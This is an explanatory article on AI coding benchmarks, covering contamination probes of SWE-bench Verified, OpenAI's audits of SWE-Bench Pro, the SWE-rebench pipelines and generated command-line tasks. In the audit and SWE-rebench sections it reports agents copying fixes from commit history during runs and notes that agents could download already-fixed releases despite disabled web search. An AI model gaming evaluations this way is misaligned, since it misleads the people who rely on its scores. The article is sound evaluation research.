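GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, comes from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter of that name was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it was working on might be older. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes, which would be an example of exposure to the source, as described in the first section.

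Memorization of this kind can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each solve 90% of the 418 tasks without known faults. Model A fails all 82 faulty tasks and scores 75.2%. Model B is no better at programming but has memorized enough to pass 31 of the faulty tasks, so it scores 81.4%. The 6.2-point gap is slightly larger than the improvement in the record score over the previous six months. This is the unequal luck on invalid items described in the previous section, caused here by training data.

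To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in Verified, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit task-specific information from the model under test. After each answer, it could adjust its approach by changing the system prompt, rephrasing its questions or supplying the first words of the reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answer and could have given it away, a second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for leaks. People then reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

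The published transcripts vary in how much they prove, and Gemini's is the most convincing. Given little more than the ID of a Django task, the model produced details of the issue and the complete fix, along with the correct line numbers. The fix changes the end of two patterns for valid usernames so that they no longer accept a trailing line break.

GPT-5.2 received part of an issue title about a needless database query when the username is missing. It produced the two lines the developer had added, including a condition about missing passwords that was not in the hint. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 placed the lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another field name. There, they could reject valid logins on a site that identifies users by email address. The model had evidently memorized the wording of the fix but not its place in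 the code.

Claude's transcript is weaker evidence. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, and named the right file and method. But the fix was to delete that passage, so the passage was already in the public code, and a model could have learned it from an old copy of Astropy without seeing the pull request. An agent attempting the task can also read those lines in its environment.

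OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions during training. It does not say how many of the 500 tasks the probe succeeded on, so the transcripts cannot show how much memory raised any model's score. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared results on tasks from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones when given the files that needed editing. But with scores that low, the comparison could hardly have detected much effect from memory.

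### A successor with the gaps filled in

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid both contamination and unfair tests. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are published. Each task starts from a pair of consecutive commits (saved versions of the code), so it does not need a well-written issue. The fixes are larger than in the original SWE-bench, averaging 107 changed lines across four files compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files. To limit contamination, the public tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes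 modified versions to share the code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid such code for legal reasons. The remaining tasks come from a separate group of copyleft projects and from private code bought from startups.

To make the tests fair, people rewrote the available text into a problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests and the gold patch. If a test checks for a specific error message, the requirements give its wording. If the tests depend on new functions, the instruction also includes an interface with their names and locations. Listing `get_annotation` in such an interface would have fixed the pylint task.

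Without the requirements and the interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. Part of the drop may also occur because, without a list of requirements, the agent must also decide what to build.

Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the 23.3% comes from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. GPT-5 at its high setting scored 25.9% under those limits, but 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results, where Scale had lifted the cost limit.

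### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI published this second audit on July 8, 2026, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

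In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, ran the tests and searched each project's code, which helped them distinguish missing requirements from those a programmer could infer from nearby code. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task, forming an opinion from the problem statement, tests and gold patch before consulting the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

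| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | At least 27.4% or 34.1% |

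Pro has a higher rate of known flaws than Verified when both are measured as a share of the whole set, although the two audits used different methods and looked for somewhat different faults. The headline figures, 59.4% for Verified and 30% for Pro, are not directly comparable because the Verified figure is a share of only the reviewed tasks, while the Pro figure is a share of the whole set.

OpenAI sorted the flaws in Pro into four types. Two were familiar from Verified, and the pylint and SymPy tasks illustrate them. The third is misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalog, in which the instruction called for one space but the hidden test expected two. The fourth is low-coverage tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from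 the email service Tutanota. The tests check the task's core function but leave out some details in the list of requirements.

| Flaw | Effect on grading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | Correct work fails because it lacks an unstated implementation detail | The function name in pylint-4551 |
| Underspecified instruction | Correct work fails because it lacks a feature that a solver could not infer | Composite moduli in sympy-18199 |
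| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete work passes | Unchecked requirements in the Tutanota task |
| Misleading instruction | Work that follows the instruction fails | One space or two in the Open Library task |

The reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1%, or about 30, in the agent-assisted review. That difference of roughly 39 tasks accounts for most of the gap between 200 and 249. It also affects how to interpret the audit's findings about scores, because low-coverage tests raise scores while the other flaws mostly lower them.

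A score of 80.3% means that the best model passed about 587 tasks. The agent-assisted review left only 531 tasks unflagged, and the engineers left 482, so the model must have passed at least 56 tasks that the agent-assisted review classed as broken, or 105 that the engineers did. Tasks with low-coverage tests can account for only about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105, even if the model passed all of them. The rest, at least 26 or 36 tasks, must have had tests that the reviewers thought would reject correct work, or instructions they thought were misleading. The model may have filled in missing details from the project's conventions, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. The model may also have memorized the answers or found them.

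There is evidence for both of these last routes. In February, OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. However, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that by April, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 carried a note about signs of memorization next to its Pro score. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar note. Copyleft licenses had evidently not kept all of the material out of training data.

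Agents can also find an answer during the run. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history. A builder can prevent this without changing the tasks. When Epoch AI runs Verified, it blocks network access and deletes all history after the issue date, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

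### How far the audit can be trusted

The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no in-depth review. The filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and a task with weak tests may produce few failures, so low-coverage tests are the flaw it was most likely to miss.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also reports an audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks cannot be solved. This is compatible with OpenAI's results if low-coverage tasks, which an agent can pass, are excluded. The agent-assisted review then flagged 23.3% of the benchmark and the engineers' review 24.7%. The two audits started from different selections and reached similar upper figures for unfair tasks, but they may not have flagged the same tasks.

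Outsiders cannot check that because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, though it released the annotations behind Verified in 2024. The omission matters more because OpenAI competes on the benchmark it was judging. On the Artificial Analysis index, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark, Codex's overall result rose from 65 to 76. OpenAI's stake in the result does not make its audit wrong, and the independent audit partly supports it, but published labels would let Scale AI and others contest individual verdicts.

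Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's findings. Its benchmark page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes the human checks on instructions and tests but does not mention the findings. According to the project page for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the company had already removed some tests in February, five months before the audit, that it had included by mistake or that had gone out of date. Some of the outdated tests passed only if the year was 2025.

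### Tests written for colleagues

OpenAI traces the flaws to what the source material was written for. Developers write issues and pull requests for their collaborators, often during a long discussion. An issue can be vague because the developer who takes it on can ask the user to clarify. A test in a pull request only has to confirm one particular change, which the test's writer can see. A test that imports `get_annotation` is fine in pylint's own repository because the function exists by the time anyone runs the test. SymPy's developer had a good reason to fix three related problems together. The tests become unfair when a benchmark uses them to grade an agent that has only the issue and must write its own fix.

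SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements to the instruction in an attempt to restore the results of the discussion. These requirements serve partly as an intermediate representation, but people wrote them after the tests and solution existed, working backward from both. If the writers miss a requirement, the task is underspecified. Each sentence they add can also contradict the tests, as the instruction about a single space did in the Open Library task.

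With the second audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and did not name a replacement. It called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, so that the instruction and the tests serve the same purpose from the start. Continually collecting new issues costs less than paying for handwritten tasks and helps against memorized fixes, but new issues can omit a function's name just as old ones can.

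## Continuous collection of fresh coding tasks: SWE-rebench

New issues appear on GitHub every day, but turning one into a task means installing the project as it stood at the time and getting its tests to run. SWE-bench did this by hand for 12 projects. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, gave the job to a language model, so they could cover thousands of projects and repeat the process as new issues came in. Their employer, the cloud company Nebius, publishes a large set of tasks, some many years old, for training agents, and runs a leaderboard that tests models on recent tasks. The first version of the training set had 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories.

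### Installation recipes written by a model

The pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. It applies SWE-bench's filters and also rejects pull requests that touch more than 15 files or are linked to several issues. The last rule should exclude cases like sympy-18199. About 153,400 candidates remain.

Next, the pipeline groups the candidates by project version, so that tasks from the same version can share an environment. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, picks the files likely to explain installation from a list of file names, reads them and writes a recipe. This is a short record of the Python version, the packages to install and the commands for installing the project and running its tests. If the installation or the tests fail with an error, the model gets the error log and revises the recipe. The recipe is an intermediate representation of the environment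 only, since the instruction and the tests come straight from the project's history.

In one published example, the project supported Python 3.6 to 3.10, and the model chose 3.9 as a safe middle ground. It also replaced the documented test command with a simpler one. The pipeline tests such guesses with SWE-bench's fail-to-pass check, and it rejects a task if any test from the pull request fails after the fix. It then records the exact version of every installed library, because a later rebuild could otherwise install newer versions that break the tests.

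The model produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. On 18 SWE-bench tasks with known manual setups, it found a working recipe for six tasks when it generated one recipe per task, eight when it generated three, and nine when it generated ten. Some attempts failed because the pipeline could not read the output of unusual test frameworks such as Django's. Automatic setup therefore favors projects with conventional installation and test output.

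### Quality labels in place of reviewers

Human ratings like those used for SWE-bench Verified would be impractical for 21,336 tasks, so Badertdinov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on more than 3,800 examples from those ratings. The model receives the issue, the developer's fix and the tests, and predicts whether the issue is unclear, whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and whether the task would take more than an hour. They tested its predictions for each label on 413 tasks held back from training.

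| Label | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Model before fine-tuning | Model after fine-tuning | Share of positive cases found after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear issue | 80% | 80% | 79% | 20% |
| Unfair tests | 56% | 60% | 67% | 42% |
| More than an hour's work | 76% | 68% | 81% | 71% |

The difficulty label is useful, and the label for unfair tests is somewhat better than guessing. The label for unclear issues is only as accurate as calling every issue clear, and fine-tuning reduced the share of unclear issues the model found from 26% to 20%.

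The labels are only metadata, so tasks with bad ratings stay in the set and are used in training unless someone filters them out. In one task from 2019, a user of a small library called typedflow complained that "the new syntax doesn't work" and mentioned the life of cache tables. The new test checks that one particular field equals 1. The model rated the issue 3 for clarity, the worst score on the scale used for Verified.

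For the first leaderboard, Badertdinov and colleagues selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories. Each task had to have an issue from 2025, a fix in at most three files and a low or moderate difficulty label. They also dropped tasks whose tests initially failed with an import or attribute error, which should exclude cases like the pylint task, where a test imported `get_annotation`. They did not filter tasks by the labels for unclear issues and unfair tests.

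### Version 2: an agent that works out the setup

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the pipeline to 20 languages and used an interactive agent to write recipes, replacing the earlier fixed sequence of steps. The new set has 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories, or about one task for every 920 pull requests the pipeline started with.

| Requirement | Candidates left | Removed at this stage |
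|---|---|---|
| None (all collected pull requests) | 29,511,758 | |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 70.9% |
| Is linked to an issue | 805,598 | 90.6% |
| Comes from a repository with enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 27.5% |
| Setup works and at least one test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 92.9% |
| Judge models consider the issue clear | 33,049 | 20.1% |
| Tests give the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 2.9% |

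The agent works in a container, where it tries installation commands, reads the errors and tries again, for about 25 turns on average. It does this once per repository, on the code version for the newest task, and the pipeline reuses the resulting setup for the older tasks. This keeps the cost of model calls to about nine cents per repository, or $1,900 in total. But an older task may need an older compiler or library, so some candidate tasks probably fail only because the setup is too new for them.

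To compare setup methods, Badertdinov and colleagues used 103 repositories with working manual setups. An automatic setup counted as a success only if it produced the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual one. The non-interactive method succeeded in 12.1% of cases with one attempt and 15.7% with ten. The interactive agent, with the same underlying model and its longest context, succeeded in 27.1% with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. Even with a much smaller model, it beat the non-interactive method. But to save money, they allowed only one attempt per repository in the main run, which produced tasks from 4,006 of 21,692 repositories. Many of the candidates lost at the setup stage may therefore be good tasks.

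Version 2 runs the project's full test suite before and after the fix, whereas the first version ran only the tests from the pull request. A full run can show that an agent's change has broken a distant part of the program. Repeating the runs three times removed 970 tasks with unstable results.

Unlike its predecessor, version 2 removes tasks with unclear issues. Three judge models rate each issue using a prompt based on the instructions for Verified's reviewers, and a task stays only if all three rate it clear enough. In a trial on the 1,699 tasks that people had rated, people had flagged 83% of the issues that a single judge called underspecified, but the judge caught only 10% of the issues that people had flagged. Filtering with that judge alone would have lowered the share of underspecified issues in that sample from 38% to about 36%.

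Three judges should catch more than one, since a single objection removes a task. The stage removed 20.1% of the tasks, while the single judge flagged under 5% in the trial. Badertdinov and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the one-objection rule. Their closest test, judging by its figures, required all three judges to agree that an issue was unclear, and found only 6% of the unclear issues.

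They also had seven models attempt 300 of the tasks and studied the failures. From these they wrote a prompt that flags problems such as function names that the tests require but the issue leaves out. Models did far worse on flagged tasks than on unflagged ones with similar languages and sizes of fix. Gemini, for example, solved 4% of the flagged tasks within three attempts and 34% of the others. The flags identify tasks that models often fail, although some of those tasks may be hard rather than faulty.

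Requiring a linked issue removes more than 90% of the pull requests with tests. To use some of the removed pull requests, Badertdinov and colleagues released about 120,000 more tasks, with instructions that a model wrote from each pull request's description and code. Because the code contains the solution, the instructions can reveal it. A judge model checked 509 of these instructions and found that 23% revealed some implementation details and 2.4% explicitly revealed the solution.

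### How the choice of repositories changes the results

Over half of SWE-bench's tasks come from two projects. In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025) tested whether a different selection would change the scores. They built SetUpAgent, which also extracts installation commands from a project's files and repairs them after errors. It excludes Python libraries released after the issue, to reproduce the conditions of the time. It accepts a setup if a model judges that the installation worked and at least 95% of the tests pass.

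They used it to build two benchmarks, SWA-Bench and SWEE-Bench. SWA-Bench contains applications, unlike SWE-bench, which has only libraries. SWEE-Bench draws on a wide range of less popular Python packages, with a median of 365 GitHub stars compared with 16,000 for SWE-bench.

| | SWE-bench | SWA-Bench | SWEE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 535 | 885 |
| Repositories | 12 | 44 | 366 |
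| Lines of code in the project (average) | 321,000 | 112,000 | 14,800 |
| Words in the issue (average) | 181 | 240 | 125 |
| Lines changed by the fix (average) | 41 | 104 | 170 |
| Tasks solved with GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 15.1% |
| Tasks solved with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| Tasks solved with GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.0% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Haiku were all tested with the same agent program, AutoCodeRover. On SWE-bench, GPT-4o solved twice as many tasks as GPT-4o mini, but on SWA-Bench it solved only slightly more than GPT-4o mini and slightly fewer than Haiku. A team choosing a model to maintain an application could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from SWE-bench.

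Within each benchmark, GPT-4o did worse on tasks with longer fixes, with rank correlations between −0.28 and −0.40. But fix length does not fully explain the low score on SWA-Bench, because fixes are even longer on average in SWEE-Bench, where GPT-4o did nearly as well as on SWE-bench.

Automatic setup also affects which projects enter the benchmark. SetUpAgent could install only 44 of 154 suitable applications. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five failures by hand. In three of them, the only documented way to test the application was to run Docker containers, which SetUpAgent does not support. Applications made up of several services, such as a website with its own database, are therefore probably underrepresented. Version 2 of SWE-rebench has a similar limit because each project must fit in a single container.

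### Comparing dates

The leaderboard deals with contamination by comparing dates. Nebius' *SWE-rebench*, the launch announcement, lists contamination tracking tied to model release dates among the benchmark's main features. If *dᵢ* is the date of issue *i* and *rₘ* is the release date of model *m*, the rule treats the task as clean for that model when

$$
d_i > r_m
$$

Nebius publishes results that include older tasks, but highlights them in red on the SWE-rebench leaderboard as potentially contaminated. The rule is strict, because a model's training data must end before its release, often by several months. Using the end of the training data instead would leave more clean tasks for each model. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, describes the tasks as collected "after model training cutoffs". But anyone can check a release date, while developers don't always disclose a cut-off,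 and a stated one may not cover data added in later rounds of training.

If memorized fixes raise scores, models should do worse on tasks from after their training cut-off. On SWA-Bench, GPT-4o solved 12.2% of the tasks from before its cut-off and 7.2% of those from after it. Vergopoulos and colleagues report a p-value of 2.65% for this drop and read it as a sign of contamination. But it was the only significant result in six comparisons (three models on two benchmarks). If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effect, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least one p-value this low. On SWEE-Bench, GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. Vergopoulos and colleagues suggest that models were trained less on the obscure packages in SWEE-Bench, which is plausible but would need more data to confirm.

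Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open models on Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. All seven scored lower on the new tasks. The March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 39.7% to 21.3%. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination might have inflated some of the Verified scores. But the human review behind Verified had doubled GPT-4o's score, and SWE-rebench had no similar review. That difference could explain a gap of this size without any memorization.

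A comparison within SWE-rebench avoids this problem, because the same pipeline produced all the tasks. Across 13 model configurations, the average score was 12.5% on tasks from January 2025 and 13.0% on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 fell noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. That drop could easily be chance, since the published percentages imply samples of 117 and 105 tasks, and the difference therefore has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 also came out in mid-April, after most of the tasks in both groups. These score gaps are much weaker evidence that models memorized fixes than the transcripts in which models reproduced fixes for OpenAI.

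### What a recent date does not rule out

With few exceptions, a model cannot have seen the fix for a recent issue in training, but it may still be familiar with the project. A model trained on years of Django's code, documentation and release notes may be able to predict where a new bug is likely to be, so a company with private code cannot expect the same results. The effect measured so far is small, however. Vergopoulos and colleagues found no significant correlation between GPT-4o's success and a repository's age or popularity in any of their three benchmarks.

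A new task can also be trivial. In one SWE-rebench task, a user of scikit-rf, a library for radio engineering, quotes two faulty lines, asks whether they should test `y` instead of `x`, and includes the corrected lines. GPT-4.1 found the function, made the suggested change, ran the tests and submitted. The task measures whether an agent can apply a given correction. The descriptions of both pipeline versions include no check for issues that contain their own solution. On SWE-bench, GPT-4o did better when the issue quoted more lines of the fix, so such issues may affect scores.

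Tasks also age quickly. In spring 2026, the leaderboard used 57 problems from February. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, so under the leaderboard's rule all 57 were potentially contaminated for that model, and clean results required the next batch. Nebius publishes the tasks with ready-made containers, which makes them easy to inspect but also to train on.

Scores from different months are hard to compare. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on the February ones. A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, went from 43.8% to 57.4%, so the ranking of the two also reversed. The models were the same in both months, but the tasks were different, and Nebius also changed the method in February by removing an 80-step limit and adding interfaces like those in SWE-Bench Pro to some instructions. The interfaces should make the tests fairer, but the changes mean that later scores are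 not directly comparable with earlier ones.

To make models comparable within a month, Nebius runs them all in the same simple agent program, with the same prompt and up to 128,000 tokens of context. Nebius says on the SWE-rebench site that other SWE-bench scores are hard to compare because they come from different agent programs and sometimes report only the best run. Each model attempts every task five times. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, and the tenth entry scored 60.0%. The published standard error for the leading score was 0.66 points, but this covers only the variation between runs. Because there were only 57 tasks, the choice of tasks adds up to about 6 points of uncertainty when a score is used to estimate general ability. This uncertainty affects the gaps between models less, since they all face the same tasks, but another month's tasks could still reorder the top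 ten.

Nebius has since moved toward larger batches. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, an update for March, April and part of May 2026 added 110 tasks. Larger batches give steadier scores, but they delay clean results. By late June the leaderboard's full collection contained 860 Python tasks, though most of them are too old to count as clean for a new model.

### Answers within an agent's reach

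Comparing dates addresses only what a model saw in training. SWE-rebench needs a merged fix to check each task's tests, so even for a recent issue, the answer is already on GitHub when an agent starts work.

Nebius turns off web search in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which it tests alongside the models. A third agent, Junie, had no such setting, and Nebius checked by hand that Junie's runs did not rely on web search "beyond the task's original GitHub repository". However, that repository contains the fix. Turning off web search may also not be enough to keep agents from finding the fix. The 2025 prompt let them install missing packages, and an agent that can reach the public package index can download a later release of the same project with the bug already fixed.

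### Benchmarks that models cannot learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) objects to constantly refreshed benchmarks because new tasks soon end up in training data and a changing test gives no stable baseline for measuring progress. It proposes publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but not learn from.

As a language model reads a question, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. The model can then start writing an answer from these stored numbers and one more set for the last token, without the words. In their method, benchmark builders would run the questions through a widely used model and publish the numbers in place of the text, with the expected answers in plain text. Anyone testing a different model would first translate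 the numbers into that model's internal format.

For the method to work, recovering the question from the published form must be impractical, a model must answer about as well as it would from the text, and the translation must work across models. As evidence that these conditions can be met, Al-Lawati and colleagues cite earlier research on parts of the method but report no trial of the whole. They acknowledge that attackers have reconstructed text from stored keys and values, although this works less well on many newer models. Storage is a smaller obstacle because compression could reduce the keys and values for 100,000 tokens from 50 gigabytes to about 350 megabytes for one fairly small model.

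The scheme would mainly prevent accidental contamination, since a program that collects web text for training would find no questions to copy. A developer could still train on the benchmark deliberately, because a model that can answer from the stored numbers can also compute the probability of the published answer, and the developer could use that probability for training. This contradicts the argument by the scheme's proponents that training needs the full text of the question.

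Hiding the questions would also make faults harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers found the flaws in Verified and SWE-Bench Pro by reading the instructions alongside the tests, which outsiders could not do with a list of numbers. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest comparing models' results on the original and encoded versions, but an underspecified question would pass that check because it is equally underspecified in both.

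They say the method suits single questions but fits poorly with agent benchmarks, where each action changes what the model reads next. A coding agent has to read files and error messages as text. Encoding the issue would also leave the original issue and its fix on GitHub, where they could still enter the next model's training data.

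## Generated command-line tasks: FACET and ClawForge

SWE-rebench can take most parts of a task from a project's history. Most command-line work, such as cleaning a spreadsheet or tidying a release calendar, leaves no record of issues and merged fixes, so a pipeline has to generate every part of the task. These parts can be inconsistent. For example, the instruction may name a file that the environment lacks, or the solution may expect a different column heading.

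FACET and ClawForge prevent drift in different ways. FACET builds a working container first, and a language model writes the remaining parts of the task while inspecting the container. ClawForge starts from templates, and a program fills in all the parts from the same values.

Shi and colleagues built FACET, released in August 2026, mainly to produce training material. A large model attempted its 6,078 tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 1,200 of the successful attempts. One with 27 billion parameters improved from 40.8% to 47.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training tasks and benchmark tasks both need an instruction, environment, solution and verifier that are consistent with one another. But if a verifier rejects correct work, fine-tuning on successful attempts loses one example, while a benchmark counts a failure against the model.

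### From skills to a scenario

FACET starts from 71,341 public agent skills (reusable instructions and scripts). For each skill, a model suggests who might use it, for what goal, and what the files would look like before and after. The pipeline groups skills with similar suggestions, and a judge model keeps the groups whose skills complement each other and can run in a terminal. This produced 7,852 scenarios, each paired with the skills it needs.

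Shi and colleagues argue that a task a model wrote directly from a pair of skills would use only the most obvious capability of each. The pipeline therefore first works out how the skills could serve a single user, which intermediate files would connect them, and what a finished result would look like. It stores these decisions in a five-part record. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | What it describes | Example |
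|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the user wants and what the agent must deliver | A weekly sales report that counts each order once |
| Context | The setting and the reason for the request | A shop manager needs the report for a meeting |
| Capability | What each skill contributes and how the skills connect | One skill removes duplicate orders, the other summarizes the result |
| State | The situation at the start, in between and at the end | Raw orders, cleaned orders, finished report |
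| Inputs, outputs and tools | Files, formats, paths, services and software | `orders.csv`, `clean.csv`, `report.md`, Python |

A model then merges the five parts into one description and derives two shorter documents from it. The solution reference lists the setup, the steps and the intermediate files. The instruction reference, which the model writes with access to the solution reference, lists the goal, inputs, deliverables and constraints. Another model checks that the two documents assume the same starting state and outcome, that the solution covers every requirement in the instruction, and that every required effect will be visible at the end.

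### Building the environment first

A container built from these text documents may not match them. The model that creates `orders.csv` might name a column `order_ref`, although the description says `order_id`. If another model writes the solution from the description alone, its script will look for a column that does not exist.

FACET therefore builds the environment before it writes anything else. An agent plans the files, services and software, then creates or downloads them. It may add extra records and distracting entries to make the data look less artificial. If the container fails to build or start, the agent gets the error and the original description, and can try up to three repairs. Including the description should keep the agent from dropping a requirement just to make the build succeed.

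The other parts follow in a fixed order. Using the symbols from the first section, with *R*ᵢ for the instruction reference and *R*ₛ for the solution reference, the inputs to each step are

$$
\begin{aligned}
I &\leftarrow (R_I,\; e_0)\\
S &\leftarrow (I,\; R_S,\; e_0)\\
V &\leftarrow (I,\; R_S,\; e_0,\; e_S)
\end{aligned}
$$

The instruction, solution and verifier all depend on *e*₀, the real state of the container. If the column is called `order_ref` there, each of the three models has access to that name. The pipeline runs the solution before it writes the verifier, so the model that writes the verifier also has access to *e*ₛ, the resulting state.

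### Tracing a failure to one part

Each draft is then checked in clean containers against the acceptance rule from the first section. When a check fails, a model reads the log and judges which part caused the failure.

| Failure | Part that the pipeline repairs |
|---|---|
| The container does not build or start | Environment |
| The reference solution crashes | Solution |
| The tests do not load, or an assertion is faulty | Verifier |
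| The instruction does not match the files | Instruction or environment, depending on which is wrong |

The pipeline changes only that part and repeats the whole validation, up to five times. Rewriting everything could introduce contradictions into parts that already worked.

More than half of the final set passed validation only after repair. Of the 7,852 pairs, 7,504 led to a working environment. Shi and colleagues dropped 58 of these candidates for weak verifiers, ambiguous deliverables and similar faults. Of the 7,446 that remained, 2,856 passed validation at the first attempt and 3,222 after repair.

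FACET also compares three complete pipelines on the same 500 inputs. A simplified version of FACET, which turned each skill pair directly into a fixed plan, produced 437 packages with all the required files, but only 78 were valid tasks, so a complete set of files doesn't guarantee that a task works. A reproduction of the method behind TerminalWorld, a set of tasks built from terminal recordings, produced 139 valid tasks. The full FACET pipeline produced 350, of which 182 needed no repair. The pipelines differ in too many ways to credit any single feature for these results.

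Repair can also introduce errors. Suppose the instruction asks for normal rounding, but the reference solution rounds a total down and the verifier correctly rejects the result. If the model misidentifies the verifier as faulty and changes it to match the solution, the task will pass validation with a wrong answer built in.

### Which part to write first

To test the order of writing, Shi and colleagues built tasks from the same 100 scenario-skill pairs in three ways.

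| | Solution, then verifier | Verifier, then solution | All parts in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that reached validation | 99 | 91 | 96 |
| Valid before repair | 46 (46.5%) | 22 (24.2%) | 36 (37.5%) |
| Share of failures due to contradictions between parts | 37.7% | 56.5% | 13.3% |
| Repair rounds allowed | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Failed tasks recovered | 37 of 53 | 41 of 69 | 29 of 60 |
| Final yield | 83 | 63 | 65 |

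FACET's own order got two more rounds of repair, so the final yields are not a fair comparison. A paired test on the 88 pairs that reached validation under all three methods is more informative. Writing the solution first succeeded on 29 pairs where the reverse order failed, and the opposite happened on 9 (p = 0.0017). These counts are consistent with the results before repair, so the unequal repair limits probably did not affect them.

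The advantage over writing everything at once is doubtful. The paired counts were 27 and 18 (p = 0.233), and the two sets of tasks were not checked equally. Shi and colleagues applied a stricter check, which requires the verifier to reject an incomplete solution, to 95 of the 96 tasks written in one call but to only 7 of the 99 written in FACET's order. Before repair, 45 of the tasks written in one call had a working reference solution, but nine of their verifiers also passed an incomplete one, which leaves the 36 in the table. Without that check the two rates would be almost identical, at 46.9% for a single call and 46.5% for FACET's order. A single call was also faster, at 2.8 minutes per task compared with 4.1.

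Testing incomplete solutions is a useful addition to the acceptance rule. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) instruct their task-writing agent to make sure that the verifier rejects the reference solution when its most important step is left out.

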